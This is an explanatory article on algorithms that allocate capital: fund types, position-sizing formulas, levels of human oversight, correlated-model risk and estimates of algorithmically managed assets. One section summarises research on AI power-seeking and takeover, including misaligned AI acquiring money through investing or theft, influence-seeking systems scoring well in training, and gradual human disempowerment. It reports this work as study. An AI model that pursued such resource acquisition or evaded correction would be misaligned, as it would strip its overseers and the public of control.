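# Algorithms that allocate capital in hedge funds, AI-run funds and private investment

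## How an investment decision is made, and which parts a machine can take over

Algorithmic capital allocation is the use of computer models to decide which shares and bonds a fund buys, how much of each it holds, which start-ups an investor meets, and how a fund votes the shares it owns. Index funds have followed written formulas since the 1970s, and funds that trade on statistical models have existed for almost as long. Newer models learn rules from data, and the newest can read a company's filings, write code and send orders.

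A systematic fund, or quant fund, trades according to models or written rules that people design and supervise. In a discretionary fund, a person decides each investment, whatever tools they use. The distinction is not clear-cut, because an investment decision has several parts. Different people usually handle these parts, and a machine can take over one without taking over the rest.

### From the saver to the company

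When a teacher pays part of each month's salary into a pension fund, the money joins a pool. The fund's trustees decide roughly how much of the pool to put in shares, how much in bonds and how much risk to take. They may invest it themselves or hire an outside manager. Either way, somebody writes a mandate, the document that sets out what the manager may buy, what is off limits and which benchmark the manager has to beat. The manager owes the client a fiduciary duty, the legal duty to act with care and loyalty in the client's interest. The money then counts towards the manager's assets under management, the value of what a firm or fund invests for its clients.

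The next step is to collect data. Analysts, or the engineers who maintain a firm's databases, gather prices, company accounts, economic statistics, news, and sometimes less common data such as card spending or satellite pictures of car parks. This step limits all the later ones, because a fact that never reaches the database cannot affect a trade.

An analyst or a model turns the data into a signal, which is a forecast of an asset's future return. In a discretionary fund, the signal might be an analyst's view, after three weeks studying a retailer's accounts, that its shares will beat cash by 4% over the coming year. In a systematic fund, a model can produce the same kind of forecast for several thousand companies overnight.

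Portfolio construction then turns signals and risk estimates into position sizes. A portfolio manager or an optimisation program has to weigh the retailer against everything else the fund could hold. The next step is execution. An order for two million shares would move the price if it reached the market all at once, so a trader or a trading program splits it into smaller orders and places them over hours or days.

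The teacher's pension fund now owns a small part of the retailer, and its shares let it vote on directors, executive pay and mergers. Funds mostly vote by proxy, meaning someone votes at the shareholder meeting on the owners' behalf. A manager's own governance staff may decide how to vote, often with help from a proxy adviser, a firm that researches ballot items and recommends votes.

Machines already work at several of these points. IOSCO's *Artificial Intelligence in Capital Markets* (2025), a consultation report from the international organisation of securities regulators, lists uses including extracting information from company accounts and social media, forecasting prices, optimising portfolios and trading.

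### The vehicles

The teacher's money went through a pension fund, which invests contributions now to pay retirement incomes later. A sovereign wealth fund similarly invests a state's money, often from oil or trade surpluses. Both tend to be large and to invest for the long term, and both hand part of their money to other managers.

An index fund holds the securities in a published index, in the same proportions as the index. It skips the signal step because nobody at the fund makes forecasts. An exchange-traded fund (ETF) is a fund whose shares trade on an exchange like a stock. Many ETFs track an index, but an ETF can also hold securities picked by a model. A robo-adviser is an online service that uses a formula to build and rebalance a saver's portfolio, often from index funds and ETFs.

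Hedge funds, venture capital funds and private equity funds are private funds, which may not offer their shares to the general public. *Starting a Private Fund* (2024), by staff of the SEC, the American securities regulator, describes how the three typically differ. Hedge funds take investors' money up front and buy things they can sell quickly, such as listed shares. They often borrow, and often sell short, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less. Their investors can withdraw fairly freely. Apart from specialists such as activist funds, hedge funds do not get involved in running companies. Venture capital funds take minority stakes in start-ups and other young private companies. Private equity funds take controlling stakes in more mature companies, often with borrowed money, and involve themselves in management. Venture and private equity funds both collect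 money from investors as deals come up and restrict withdrawals.

How much of the decision a machine can take over depends on the type of fund. A hedge fund's model can turn a forecast into a position within an hour, and it has many thousands of past prices to learn from. A venture fund makes far fewer investments, negotiates the size of each one with the founders, and may wait ten years to find out whether it was right. A private equity purchase differs from most hedge fund trades in that it brings control of a company.

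### How a forecast becomes a position

Portfolio construction deserves a worked example, because it is where a number on a screen turns into money. The simplest textbook rule covers an investor who divides a portfolio between one risky asset and cash:

w = μ/(γσ²)

Here w is the share of the portfolio that goes into the risky asset. The forecast, μ, is the return the investor expects above the risk-free rate. Volatility, σ, is the standard deviation of the asset's returns, a measure of how widely they vary. Risk aversion, γ, is higher for investors who will accept less risk for a given reward. The economist Robert C. Merton first solved this problem in 1969. The explicit solution depends on an added assumption about the investor's attitude to risk (Merton, 1971), which in the version used here is that risk aversion stays the same however rich the investor becomes.

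Suppose the forecast is 4%, volatility is 20% and risk aversion is 4. Then w = 0.04/(4 × 0.04) = 0.25, so a quarter of the portfolio goes into the asset. If the forecast rises to 6% and nothing else changes, the position becomes 0.06/0.16, or 37.5%. Each extra percentage point of forecast adds 6.25 percentage points to the position. If the correct forecast was 4%, the investor is now carrying 50% more risk than she would have chosen.

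If a model supplies μ, its output therefore largely determines how much of the asset the fund buys, even if the trustees fixed the risk aversion in the mandate, a risk committee approved the formula, and a trader places the order. The volatility estimate affects the position even more, because the formula squares it. Halving σ to 10% while keeping the forecast at 4% raises the position to the entire portfolio.

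Elm Wealth (2024), an investment firm, explains why σ is squared in the formula. Multiplying both sides by σ gives the volatility of the whole portfolio on the left and μ/σ divided by γ on the right. μ/σ is the Sharpe ratio, the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the volatility of returns. In the example it is 0.2, so the investor should accept portfolio volatility of 0.2/4, or 5%, which is the result of putting a quarter of the money in an asset with 20% volatility.

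Real funds hold hundreds or thousands of assets, so the single σ² is replaced by a table of how each asset moves with every other. Managers also cap position sizes and allow for trading costs. Caps weaken the link between forecast and position but don't remove it. If the mandate limits each holding to 30%, the 6% forecast leads to a 30% position instead of 37.5%, which is still larger than the position the 4% forecast would have led to.

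Investors use the Sharpe ratio to judge funds as well as assets, but a good ratio doesn't prove skill, since a fund can earn one when the whole market does well. Alpha is the return beyond what the portfolio's exposure to the market and other known risks would explain. If a fund made 9% in a year and that exposure accounts for 7%, its alpha was 2%. A saver can get the 7% cheaply from an index fund, so a manager's higher fees are supposed to pay for the 2%.

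There is also crowding, when many funds hold similar positions, so that one fund's selling hurts the others. Under the formula, this selling can feed on itself. Suppose a dozen funds with similar data and models have each put 25% into the same asset. One of them needs cash and sells. The price drops, measured volatility rises from 20% to 30%, and the formula now gives the remaining funds a position of about 11%. If they follow it, they sell too and the price drops further, even though each fund has acted sensibly on its own terms.

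### Written rules, learned models and agents

Investment algorithms vary a good deal. In the simplest, people write the rule and a computer carries it out. For example, "Hold shares while the index is above its average of the last 200 days, otherwise hold cash" is a complete trading strategy. Anyone can read it and say in advance what it will do at any given price.

To build a model that learns from data, people choose the inputs, what to predict and which stretch of history to learn from. A fitting procedure then finds the numbers that best connect the inputs to the thing being predicted. A regression, which fits a line through past data, might have ten such numbers, and an analyst can read them off. A deep neural network can have millions, so a researcher who wants to know why it rated one retailer more highly has to investigate it almost as an outsider would.

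People in finance disagree about which methods count as AI. UK Finance (2025), a British trade association, objects to equating algorithmic trading with AI trading, and counts regression among the traditional statistical techniques that are not AI. But IOSCO lists regression among simple machine-learning methods. The same fund could truthfully tell one survey that it uses AI and another that it doesn't, so any figure for "AI-managed" money is hard to interpret without its definition.

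A language-model agent is built on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, which is trained on vast amounts of text. To let it act, developers add a way of planning, a memory, and tools such as web access, a place to run code or a connection to a broker. A person can give the agent a goal in ordinary words ("find retailers whose unsold goods are piling up and bet against them") and leave it to work out the steps.

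Newer systems can also be less repeatable. IOSCO contrasts systems that usually give the same output for the same input with newer ones that can give a range of outputs. The 200-day rule produces the same trade each time it is run on Tuesday's prices, but an agent asked the same question twice may name a different retailer the second time. This variation makes it harder to test a strategy on past data and to reconstruct afterwards why a trade happened.

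In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities internationally, suggested in its draft *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) that firms adapt their staff controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". By October the FSB had dropped the idea. The final guidance warns instead that agents "may interpret pre-defined goals in unexpected ways", according to a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). This could happen in the retailer example, because growing inventory may mean that a company is heading for trouble or that it is preparing for Christmas.

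One fund can use all of these at once. An agent reads the filings, a learned model turns the agent's findings into a forecast, and a written formula like the one above sizes the position.

### Four degrees of delegation

Knowing what kind of machine a fund uses doesn't settle how much the fund has handed over to it. For that it helps to ask what a person still does. Take the moment when the forecast goes from 4% to 6%:

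1. The machine informs. It reports the new forecast, and a portfolio manager decides whether to buy anything.
2. The machine proposes and a person approves. It drafts an order to take the position from 25% to 37.5%, and nothing happens until someone agrees.
3. The machine acts and a person may stop it. The order goes out while someone watches. That person can make an override, a decision to change, block or reduce what the model would have traded.
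4. The machine acts with no review of single decisions. People chose the model, set its limits and look at the results every month or quarter, but nobody looks at this order.

Scales of this sort come from engineering. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for operating undersea equipment remotely. The car industry's levels of driving automation are another example.

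Financial supervisors have their own terms for human oversight of AI. The FSB uses "human-in-the-loop" when a person approves every decision, and "human-on-the-loop" when a person steps in periodically or only where necessary. In May 2026 IOSCO issued a toolkit for supervisors, which Regulation Tomorrow (2026), a law-firm blog, describes as non-binding and covering everything from older machine learning to agents. According to *What IOSCO's new AI supervisory toolkit means for regulated trading firms*, an article by the software vendor ipushpull, the toolkit uses both terms and adds "human-in-control", where a person decides everything and AI has no active role, and "human-out-of-the-loop", where AI acts with no real-time review.

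Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that an agent's autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. An agent that has to consult its user before each action has little autonomy, however capable it is. A fund may likewise limit its most advanced language model to writing memos. The rule behind an index fund is very simple, but it can have a lot of autonomy because it can run without anyone reviewing individual trades.

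A fund can also delegate more at some steps than at others. A manager might write her own forecasts, approve an optimiser's proposed positions and never look at how the trading program splits up the orders. An investor learns very little from hearing such a fund described as "automated" or "human-run".

Having a person in the chain does not guarantee that they check anything. Human review requires a person with the information, time and authority to reject the machine's decision. The FSB adds that the reviewer needs an incentive to do so, and suggests that firms investigate cases where staff consistently approve an agent's recommendations unchanged. Time is often short. A reviewer with 500 proposed trades and an eight-hour day has under a minute for each, so the machine may in effect be acting alone even though a person approves every trade.

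The FSB describes kill switches that range from complete shutdown to a gradual return to human operation. But a fund that switches off its trading model still owns what the model bought, and someone has to decide what to do with those holdings, possibly in a falling market and without knowing why the model bought them.

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, doubts that firms can realistically keep a human in the loop for everything agents do, Banking Exchange reported. As a compromise, firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, according to The Express Tribune's report on the FSB's final guidance. For example, a firm could let an agent make small trades on its own but require approval for large ones.

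A lot then depends on how the firm writes the trigger. Suppose it requires approval for any change of more than five percentage points in a position. The jump from 25% to 37.5% would need a person's approval. But if the model raised its forecast by half a point a week, the position would grow by just over three points a week and reach 37.5% after four weeks without setting off the trigger. A second limit, on the total change over a month, would catch this, but only if the firm had anticipated the problem.

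## Four views on handing capital to algorithms

Whether a fund should ask a person to approve a large trade depends on what that person is likely to add, and people disagree sharply about this. Some quant managers think a person who steps in usually makes the decision worse. Others, including executives at some of the largest hedge funds, want machines to help with the research and people to make the decisions. Economists who study financial crises worry less about any single fund than about hundreds of funds running similar models. Some AI safety researchers think people who hand over enough economic decisions could lose control of the economy. These views partly overlap, since a formula could beat an analyst and still be dangerous once two hundred funds use it.

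### Rules beat judgement

The oldest evidence for this view comes from psychology. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book on two ways to make predictions about a person from facts such as test scores and life history. In the clinical method, an expert considers the case, perhaps with colleagues, and makes a judgement. In the mechanical method, someone puts the facts into a formula and accepts the answer. Meehl concluded from the studies then available that the formula usually did at least as well as the expert.

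Later reviews drew on far more studies. Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996) compared the methods across 136 studies and found the mechanical one "almost invariably equal to or superior to" the clinical one. Grove, Zald and colleagues' *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000) pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies. They had no substantial lead in more than half, but a formula that only matches an expert is usually cheaper.

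It isn't obvious how far this carries over to investing, because a share price changes when other funds act on the same forecast, while a patient's prognosis doesn't change when another hospital uses the same formula. Consistency probably carries over best. Research Affiliates, an investment firm, calls discipline the main advantage of systematic investing. People often hold on to a losing share in the hope of avoiding regret, which an algorithm doesn't feel.

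Jim Simons, the mathematician who founded the hedge fund Renaissance Technologies, used to give another reason in his talks. His firm's rule was never to override the computer, because nobody can simulate an override. A researcher can test a trading rule on twenty years of past prices, but can't work out when the boss would have stepped in. If the boss is free to step in, the test describes a strategy that the fund doesn't follow.

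Simons's argument applies to any fixed rule, including one that a person wrote. Trusting a model that learns its own rules goes further, and Cliff Asness took years to do so. He co-founded AQR, a quant firm built on "factors", characteristics such as cheapness that have been associated with higher returns over long periods. Asness used to have doubts about machine learning, particularly where data is limited, Risk.net reported in *AQR's Cliff Asness*. By April 2025, machine learning was behind about a fifth of the trading signals in AQR's flagship multi-strategy fund, according to Bloomberg Law's *AQR Bets on Machine Learning as Asness Becomes AI Believer* (2025).

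Asness has described AQR's greater reliance on models as "surrendering more to the machines", according to the trade article *Cliff Asness Accelerates AI Push at AQR as Market Widens*, which quotes the Financial Times. The article reports that AQR now lets models help find signals, weight factors and construct portfolios, and that Asness thinks better returns can justify decisions that are harder to explain. His own judgement about weighting has been wrong before. In late 2019 he said it was time to put more weight on cheap shares, and the strategy then slumped again during the pandemic, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AQR's Cliff Asness says AI has now taken over parts of his job* (2024), though one badly timed call proves little about judgement in general. Asness now counts weighting among the main uses of machine learning, along with generating signals and saving time on work such as writing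 code, according to Hedgeweek's *AI is still just statistics says AQR's Cliff Asness*.

The usual objection to learned models is that they overfit, mistaking noise in past data for a lasting pattern, and more complex models can do this more easily. Bryan Kelly, AQR's head of machine learning, thinks traditional quants have worried too much about this. *AQR's hard to believe study spurs clash* (2025) describes his view that their models are so simple that they miss real patterns, while sufficiently complex ones learn not to overfit too much. Several academics have disputed his research, arguing that it relies on too narrow a dataset. AQR reports that machine learning improved its stock-selection results by 50% to 100% over a simple linear approach, but it sells such strategies, so the records of funds that have traded real money should count for more.

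### Machines assist and people decide

Other large managers use much of the same technology but set different limits on it. At a Bloomberg conference in New York in October 2026, executives from three of them described what they let AI do, according to Hedgeweek's *Citadel, Bridgewater and Man Group expand AI use but warn against overreliance*. At the hedge fund Citadel, some investment teams have built AI versions of themselves that carry out research independently. Citadel encourages its fundamental teams, which study companies' businesses and accounts, to use AI to challenge ideas and prepare for meetings, but it does not want AI to come up with the investment thesis.

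Greg Bond, chief investment officer of the British manager Man Group, warned of "cognitive surrender", in which staff come to rely too heavily on AI output. Asness sees surrendering to the machine as a way to get better decisions, but Bond thinks investing still needs human judgement and critical thinking, especially because human behaviour ultimately drives markets. Aaron Linksy of Bridgewater, a hedge fund firm that runs its own AI-driven fund, said nobody has yet worked out how to keep autonomous agents from exposing a firm to security and operational risks.

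Executives whose clients pay high fees for talented staff have an interest in saying that talent still matters. A better argument for caution about machine-made profits is older than any of these systems. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) argues that prices cannot reflect everything traders are able to find out. If they did, nobody could profit from research, and since research costs money, traders would stop doing it. Prices would then no longer reflect anyone's research, and somebody could profit by starting again, so neither situation can last.

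Grossman and Stiglitz's answer was an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium", in which prices reflect the informed traders' knowledge only partly, leaving just enough profit to pay for the research. In their model each trader either buys information at a cost c or relies on the price alone. Both sorts of trader can coexist when

V(price)/V(info) = e^(2ac)

Here V(price) is the variance of the asset's payoff as seen by a trader who knows only its price, V(info) is the variance that remains for a trader who has bought the information, and a measures how much traders dislike risk. If ac is 0.05, the ratio is about 1.105, so a trader who skips the research faces 10.5% more variance. If AI halves the cost of research, more traders buy it, prices become more informative, and the figure drops to about 5%. If the research became free, the difference in variance would disappear. At every positive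 cost, informed traders are no better off than uninformed ones after paying for their information.

A fund whose edge comes from asking a widely available model to read public filings is vulnerable, because its rivals can do the same at the same price. Research Affiliates describes how an algorithm can find a genuine mispricing, without overfitting, and still fail in live trading because other investors have already traded the mispricing away. The firm also says that systematic funds lose flexibility, because people tune the algorithms on past behaviour and markets change.

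Nothing in Grossman and Stiglitz's model favours people over machines, though. An insight that every human analyst shares is worth as little as one that every algorithm shares. To conclude that people should decide because edges erode, Bond must also assume that rivals find good judgement harder to copy than a good model. That seems plausible for a language model that anyone can rent, but is much less clear for a private model trained on data that nobody else has.

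### Many similar models acting together

A fund's clients care whether its model is right more often than an analyst would be. The risk to the financial system also depends on whether different funds' models are wrong at the same time.

Suppose 100 funds each misjudge an asset's value by a typical 10%. If their errors are independent, most of them cancel out, and the funds' average estimate is typically off by only 1%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average estimate is off by about 7%. If better models then halve each fund's error to 5% but the correlation stays the same, the average estimate is still off by about 3.6%, more than three times the error with the less accurate but independent funds. So even if formulas always estimate value more accurately than experts, the market could become less accurate if using them makes the funds' errors more correlated.

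Gensler and Bailey (2020), in *Deep Learning and Financial Stability*, made an early and influential argument that this might happen. Gensler, then a professor at MIT, later chaired the SEC. Vereckey, in *This 2020 paper details SEC chair's concerns about AI and finance*, summarises the five risks they identified. Firms train on the same datasets, which makes their models "likely to generate highly correlated predictions". The design of the models may make rare, extreme events more common. Rules written for older technology leave gaps that activity may move into. Models at different firms may coordinate, and supervisors might only discover this afterwards. Standardised chatbots could steer large numbers of customers towards the same investments.

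Gensler also pointed out that the people who build models often trained together and share habits, which he called the apprentice effect, according to Axios' *AI will be at the center of the next financial crisis* (2023). Regulation could make things worse. If supervisors restrict what models are allowed to do, the permitted ones may all act alike, and firms may all rent them from the same few trusted providers.

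Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics has worked with Andreas Uthemann on what such models would do in a crisis. Danielsson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, observes that a financial institution tries to maximise profit on perhaps 999 days out of 1,000 and to survive on the remaining day. When a shock arrives, the institution can stay, by holding its positions or even buying, or run, by selling and withdrawing funding. If the shock is small, staying is the better choice, and AI that stays will calm the market. But if others are about to run, it is better to run first. When the investment firm Archegos collapsed in 2021, Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank moved early and lost little, while Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion and Nomura $2.87 billion.

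AI systems can follow each other out of a market without communicating. When one sells, the price moves, and the others treat the move as information. Danielsson expects this to shorten crises from days or weeks to minutes or hours. Central banks respond at human speed, so a system that predicts their help will come too late has even more reason to sell quickly. He also describes a "wrong-way risk". People come to trust AI because it performs well in normal times, but it is least reliable when the stakes are highest because the data contain few extreme events.

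Official bodies share some of these concerns. The IMF warned in October 2024 that AI could make markets faster and more volatile under stress. The FSB, in November 2024, and the Bank of England, in April 2025, listed correlated behaviour among the risks AI poses to financial stability. Researchers have since begun to look for remedies. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026), for example, offers a measure of fragility and tests of possible mitigations for cases where AI wealth advisers all sell at once.

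Critics reply that finance had a monoculture long before deep learning. *SEC's AI-Driven Market Risk Worries*, an opinion article in Institutional Investor, argues that traditional quant managers all use versions of the same decades-old regressions and optimisers, and cites the losses that hit many quant funds at once in August 2007. It argues that deep neural networks should reduce herding because they differ from one another and adapt. This could well be true of networks that firms train in-house on their own data, but it's less plausible when a hundred funds send the same filing to the same rented language model. The disagreement is about how correlated the resulting trades are, and knowing what kind of model each fund uses won't settle it.

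### Economic power moving away from people

Researchers who study AI's long-term risks raise the most far-reaching worry, which has two versions. In one, people gradually give up control because competition rewards them for it. In the other, an AI system sets out to acquire resources.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make the case for the gradual version. In outline, it goes like this:

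1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present. This is partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human labour and thought.
2. If AI can do the work instead, the systems need people less, and people lose much of their influence over them.
3. Competition punishes those who hold back. AI will eventually make better and faster investment decisions, so a firm that insists on strict human oversight will lose ground to one that doesn't.
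4. Losses in one area spread to others, since economic power can buy political influence, which brings more economic power.
5. If this goes far enough, people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes, and they have no way back.

This scenario does not require any AI to seek power. Kulveit and colleagues also distinguish between relative disempowerment, in which people remain wealthy but make fewer and fewer of the economy's decisions, and absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to afford necessities. Relative disempowerment might be pleasant for quite a while. A pension saver could see her fund grow by 9% a year while nobody at the fund could explain why it held its investments.

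Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had described something similar in *What failure looks like* (2019). Machine learning is best at goals that are easy to measure, and he contrasts increasing "my wealth on paper" with increasing "my effective control over resources". He imagines investors who own shares in ever more profitable companies and try to use the profits to change the world. They end up surrounded by advisers who manipulate them into believing they have succeeded.

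Christiano's post also describes how the deliberate version could arise. Training keeps whatever behaviour scores well, and a system seeking influence would have good reason to score well because people give more responsibility to systems that perform. He doesn't claim to know how often training would produce such a system. It might be rare, since training changes systems gradually and early attempts to gain influence may be too clumsy to score well.

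In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses two premises to explain why an AI might want money. The first is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a very capable system need not care about what people care about. The second is that a few intermediate goals, including acquiring resources, help with almost any final goal. Even a system that only wanted to calculate digits of pi could use more computers. But Bostrom adds that agents competing with others of similar power may find that acquiring more resources isn't worthwhile. This matters for finance because financial markets are full of well-resourced competitors.

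Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, breaks the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070, each conditional on the earlier ones:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that is highly capable, makes plans, and understands what it could gain from power over people.
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy it.
3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy.
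4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, causing over $1 trillion of damage between them.
5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith's original probabilities were 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to about 5%. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%. The report lists investing, stealing, selling services and influencing rich people among the ways a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, could get money. Carlsmith says how much it could get depends on where it starts, what it can do and who is competing with it. He also expects people to catch and correct many failures. For example, a lab that sees its system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet can shut it down.

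*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment all assume uninterrupted progress in AI, which is open to question. Judging the risk of gradual disempowerment also takes different evidence from judging the risk of misaligned AI. If a fund's models have always done what their designers intended, that gives some reassurance about misaligned AI, at least for models of that kind. It gives none about gradual disempowerment, because models that work as intended and make money are the reason people would delegate more.

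### The questions that divide them

Evidence from investment firms can test much of what these views assume about finance today, but it can't settle what AI will be like in 2070. Six questions matter most.

- How much capital do algorithms actually allocate? Crowding and gradual disempowerment both become more serious as the amount grows. Fund descriptions are a poor guide, since Research Affiliates reports that the word "quant" was more likely to indicate a discretionary fund than a systematic one.
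- Do people really review the machine's decisions? If not, "machines assist and people decide" describes an intention. If so, it matters whether the reviewers' overrides help, which Simons would have doubted.
- Do the results justify more delegation? Asness's case rests on better returns. Grossman and Stiglitz's model gives reason to expect that competitors will take most of any gain.
- Would anyone notice if a model were faulty, or if someone had tampered with it? Carlsmith's hope that people will correct failures depends on this, and a profitable model may attract little scrutiny.
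- Who is legally responsible for a bad investment? Danielsson notes that AI doesn't fear prison or the loss of a bonus. A manager who remains liable for the machine's decisions does, and so has a reason to keep checking them even when competitors stop.
- Does managing capital bring power over companies? A trading model that holds a share for an hour has almost no say in how the company is run. A system that decides how a large index fund votes might have a good deal, even though it never chooses which shares to buy.

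## How much capital algorithms allocate, and how much of it people review

Algorithms allocate anywhere from less than one billion dollars to many trillions, depending on what counts. The widest definition includes all index funds, because an index fund follows a written formula. BlackRock, the largest asset manager, held $5.5 trillion in ETFs alone at the end of 2025, according to Capital Brief's *BlackRock assets hit USD14 trillion record in Q4, profit falls*, and most of its ETFs track an index. A narrower definition covers only hedge funds that trade on models. Aurum, a firm that picks hedge funds for its clients, counts these in its *Quant strategy analytics pack* (2026). *Artificial intelligence in EU investment funds* (2025), by the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, reports a very large search for funds that tell their investors they use AI.

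| What counts as algorithmic | Latest figure | Source | What the figure misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index funds | $5.5tn in BlackRock's ETFs alone (end of 2025) | Capital Brief | Other managers' index funds; it also includes some ETFs that don't track an index |
| Systematic hedge funds | $470bn in 376 funds (June 2026) | Aurum | Models inside mixed funds, and firms outside Aurum's database |
| Funds that disclose AI use | Just over €13bn in 106 EU funds (early 2024) | ESMA | Funds that use AI without saying so, and most hedge funds |
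| Funds where AI is the main driver | Roughly €0.65bn, or 5% of the €13bn | Calculated from ESMA | The same |
| Funds that advertise no human review | No reliable figure | None | |

These groups are not strictly nested. ESMA's sample contains few hedge funds, so a hedge fund counted in Aurum's $470 billion could rely heavily on machine learning and still be missing from the €13 billion.

### The systematic share of hedge funds

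Hedge funds of every kind managed a record $5.64 trillion in the third quarter of 2026, according to the data firm HFR, as reported in Hedgeweek's *Hedge fund assets edge to record $5.64tn* (2026). HFR divides the money by strategy: $1.72 trillion in equity hedge funds, $1.57 trillion in event-driven funds, $1.45 trillion in relative value and $897 billion in macro. These categories don't separate money managed by models from money managed by people. A fund that uses a model to rank shares and a fund whose analysts visit companies can both belong to equity hedge. *Hedge Fund Industry Asset Growth Shatters Records* (2026), HFR's release for the previous quarter, includes quantitative trend-followers in macro and multi-strategy funds, which may employ both human traders and models, in relative value.

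Aurum classes a fund as quant if it trades "based strictly on the buy/sell decisions of computer algorithms". Its *Hedge Fund Deep Dive* (2026) puts all the hedge funds in the same database at $3.84 trillion, so the quant share is about 12%. Mackenzie and Cooper's *AI selloff drives quant funds' worst performance since August* cites a similar S&P Global figure, roughly 10% for 2025, but that figure covers only the largest hedge funds and seems to count funds rather than dollars.

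The 12% is probably too low, because Aurum puts a whole fund under multi-strategy if discretionary trading drives a large part of its profits, even if the fund also runs many models. Multi-strategy funds manage $634 billion. Counting all of that money as systematic would raise the share to 29%, which is surely too high.

The dollar value of Aurum's 12% share depends on which industry total is used. With Intelligence's *Billion Dollar Club* estimates $4.6 trillion for the end of 2025, and ION Analytics' *Hedge Fund Industry Assets Under Management* gives $6.09 trillion for the first quarter of 2026. The share is therefore worth between $560 billion and $750 billion, or about $690 billion using HFR's total. These figures assume that funds missing from Aurum's database are as systematic as the ones in it. ION has a label for "algorithmic" funds, but it groups them under "other" with closed-end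 funds and funds with no category. The whole group holds $99 billion, so taking the label literally would put the algorithmic share of hedge fund money below 2%.

China makes the total even harder to estimate. Its hedge funds held $1.37 trillion in September 2026, and demand for quant strategies was strong, according to Hedgeweek's *Chinese hedge fund assets hit record $1.37tn as global investors seek diversification* (2026). It is unclear how much of that money is systematic and how much of it the global databases already include.

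Adding up the assets of the big quant firms doesn't show how much capital algorithms allocate, because these firms run money in other ways too. D.E. Shaw had $125 billion in November 2026, of which about $90 billion was in hedge fund strategies, $30 billion in a business that mainly buys and holds, and $5 billion in private investments, according to Hedgeweek's *DE Shaw assets hit $125bn as quant giant expands AI capabilities*. It has also raised about $6 billion for Cogence, its first fund led by human portfolio managers. Man Group's $270.9 billion covers systematic funds, discretionary funds and traditional long-only products, according to Hedgeweek's *Man Group assets hit record $270.9bn as hedge fund inflows accelerate*. Counting all of it as quant money would add an amount equal to more than half of Aurum's worldwide figure for quant funds.

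The growth in capital that algorithms allocate is easier to establish than the total. AQR added more than $50 billion of hedge fund assets in 2025 and overtook Bridgewater as the largest hedge fund manager, according to With Intelligence. Aurum's quant total grew by $67 billion in the year to June 2026, mostly because of returns of about 14%. In a Goldman Sachs survey, reported in *Hedge funds have momentum after posting double digit returns last year*, 25% of institutions and families that invest in hedge funds planned to add to quant funds, more than for any other category.

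### Assets, exposure and trading volume

All the figures so far are for clients' assets. A hedge fund can control much more than that by borrowing or by using derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on an asset the fund does not have to own.

Suppose a discretionary fund and a systematic fund each have $100 million from clients. The discretionary fund's manager buys $100 million of shares and replaces half of them over a year. The systematic fund borrows $200 million, holds $300 million of shares, and adds futures contracts on another $200 million. Its model replaces all these positions once a week, 50 weeks a year.

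| Measure | Discretionary fund | Systematic fund | Systematic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients' assets | $100m | $100m | 50% |
| Exposure | $100m | $500m | 83% |
| Purchases and sales in a year | $100m | $50bn | 99.8% |

So one person could truthfully say that the machine runs half of this market, and another that it does nearly all the trading.

The gap between assets and exposure is large. The Federal Reserve's *Leverage in the Financial Sector* puts hedge funds' total assets, including what they bought with borrowed money, at $13.7 trillion in the third quarter of 2025. That is more than two and a half times HFR's total for the end of that year, though the two don't cover exactly the same funds. Gross notional exposure, which also counts derivatives, was close to a record high relative to clients' money. The Federal Reserve's *Financial Accounts of the United States* (2026) shows that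 funds based in the United States had $2.39 trillion of net assets and another $1.63 trillion of long exposure through derivatives. Neither publication separates systematic funds from discretionary ones, so there is no reliable figure for the exposure that algorithms control.

Trading volume is a worse measure of how much capital algorithms allocate. There is no good figure for systematic funds, and the phrase "algorithmic trading" can mislead because it also covers trades that people chose and algorithms only executed. For example, an analyst may decide to buy two million shares of a retailer and have a program split up the order.

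Which measure to use depends on the worry. Assets matter most if the worry is that savers are losing control of their money. Exposure matters more for the risk of forced selling, because lenders can demand their money back when prices fall. Volume is the best guide to whose trades move prices from minute to minute. Shareholder votes come only with shares, so the systematic fund's $200 million of futures carries none.

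### What European funds tell their investors

ESMA's researchers collected 825,000 documents from 44,000 EU funds. More than half were short information sheets for investors, and the rest were prospectuses, factsheets and marketing material. The researchers used software to search the documents for "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" in 22 languages. They then read the mentions in several thousand documents to separate funds that invest with AI from funds that invest in AI companies.

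They found 145 funds that use AI, including some that have since closed. The number on the market rose from 57 at the start of 2020 to 115 in mid-2023, then fell to 106 in early 2024. Together these funds managed just over €13 billion, about 0.1% of the assets in UCITS, the EU's standard type of fund for the general public. About half of the 145 were equity funds, and 133 catered to retail investors. Only one mentioned using generative AI, in a marketing document.

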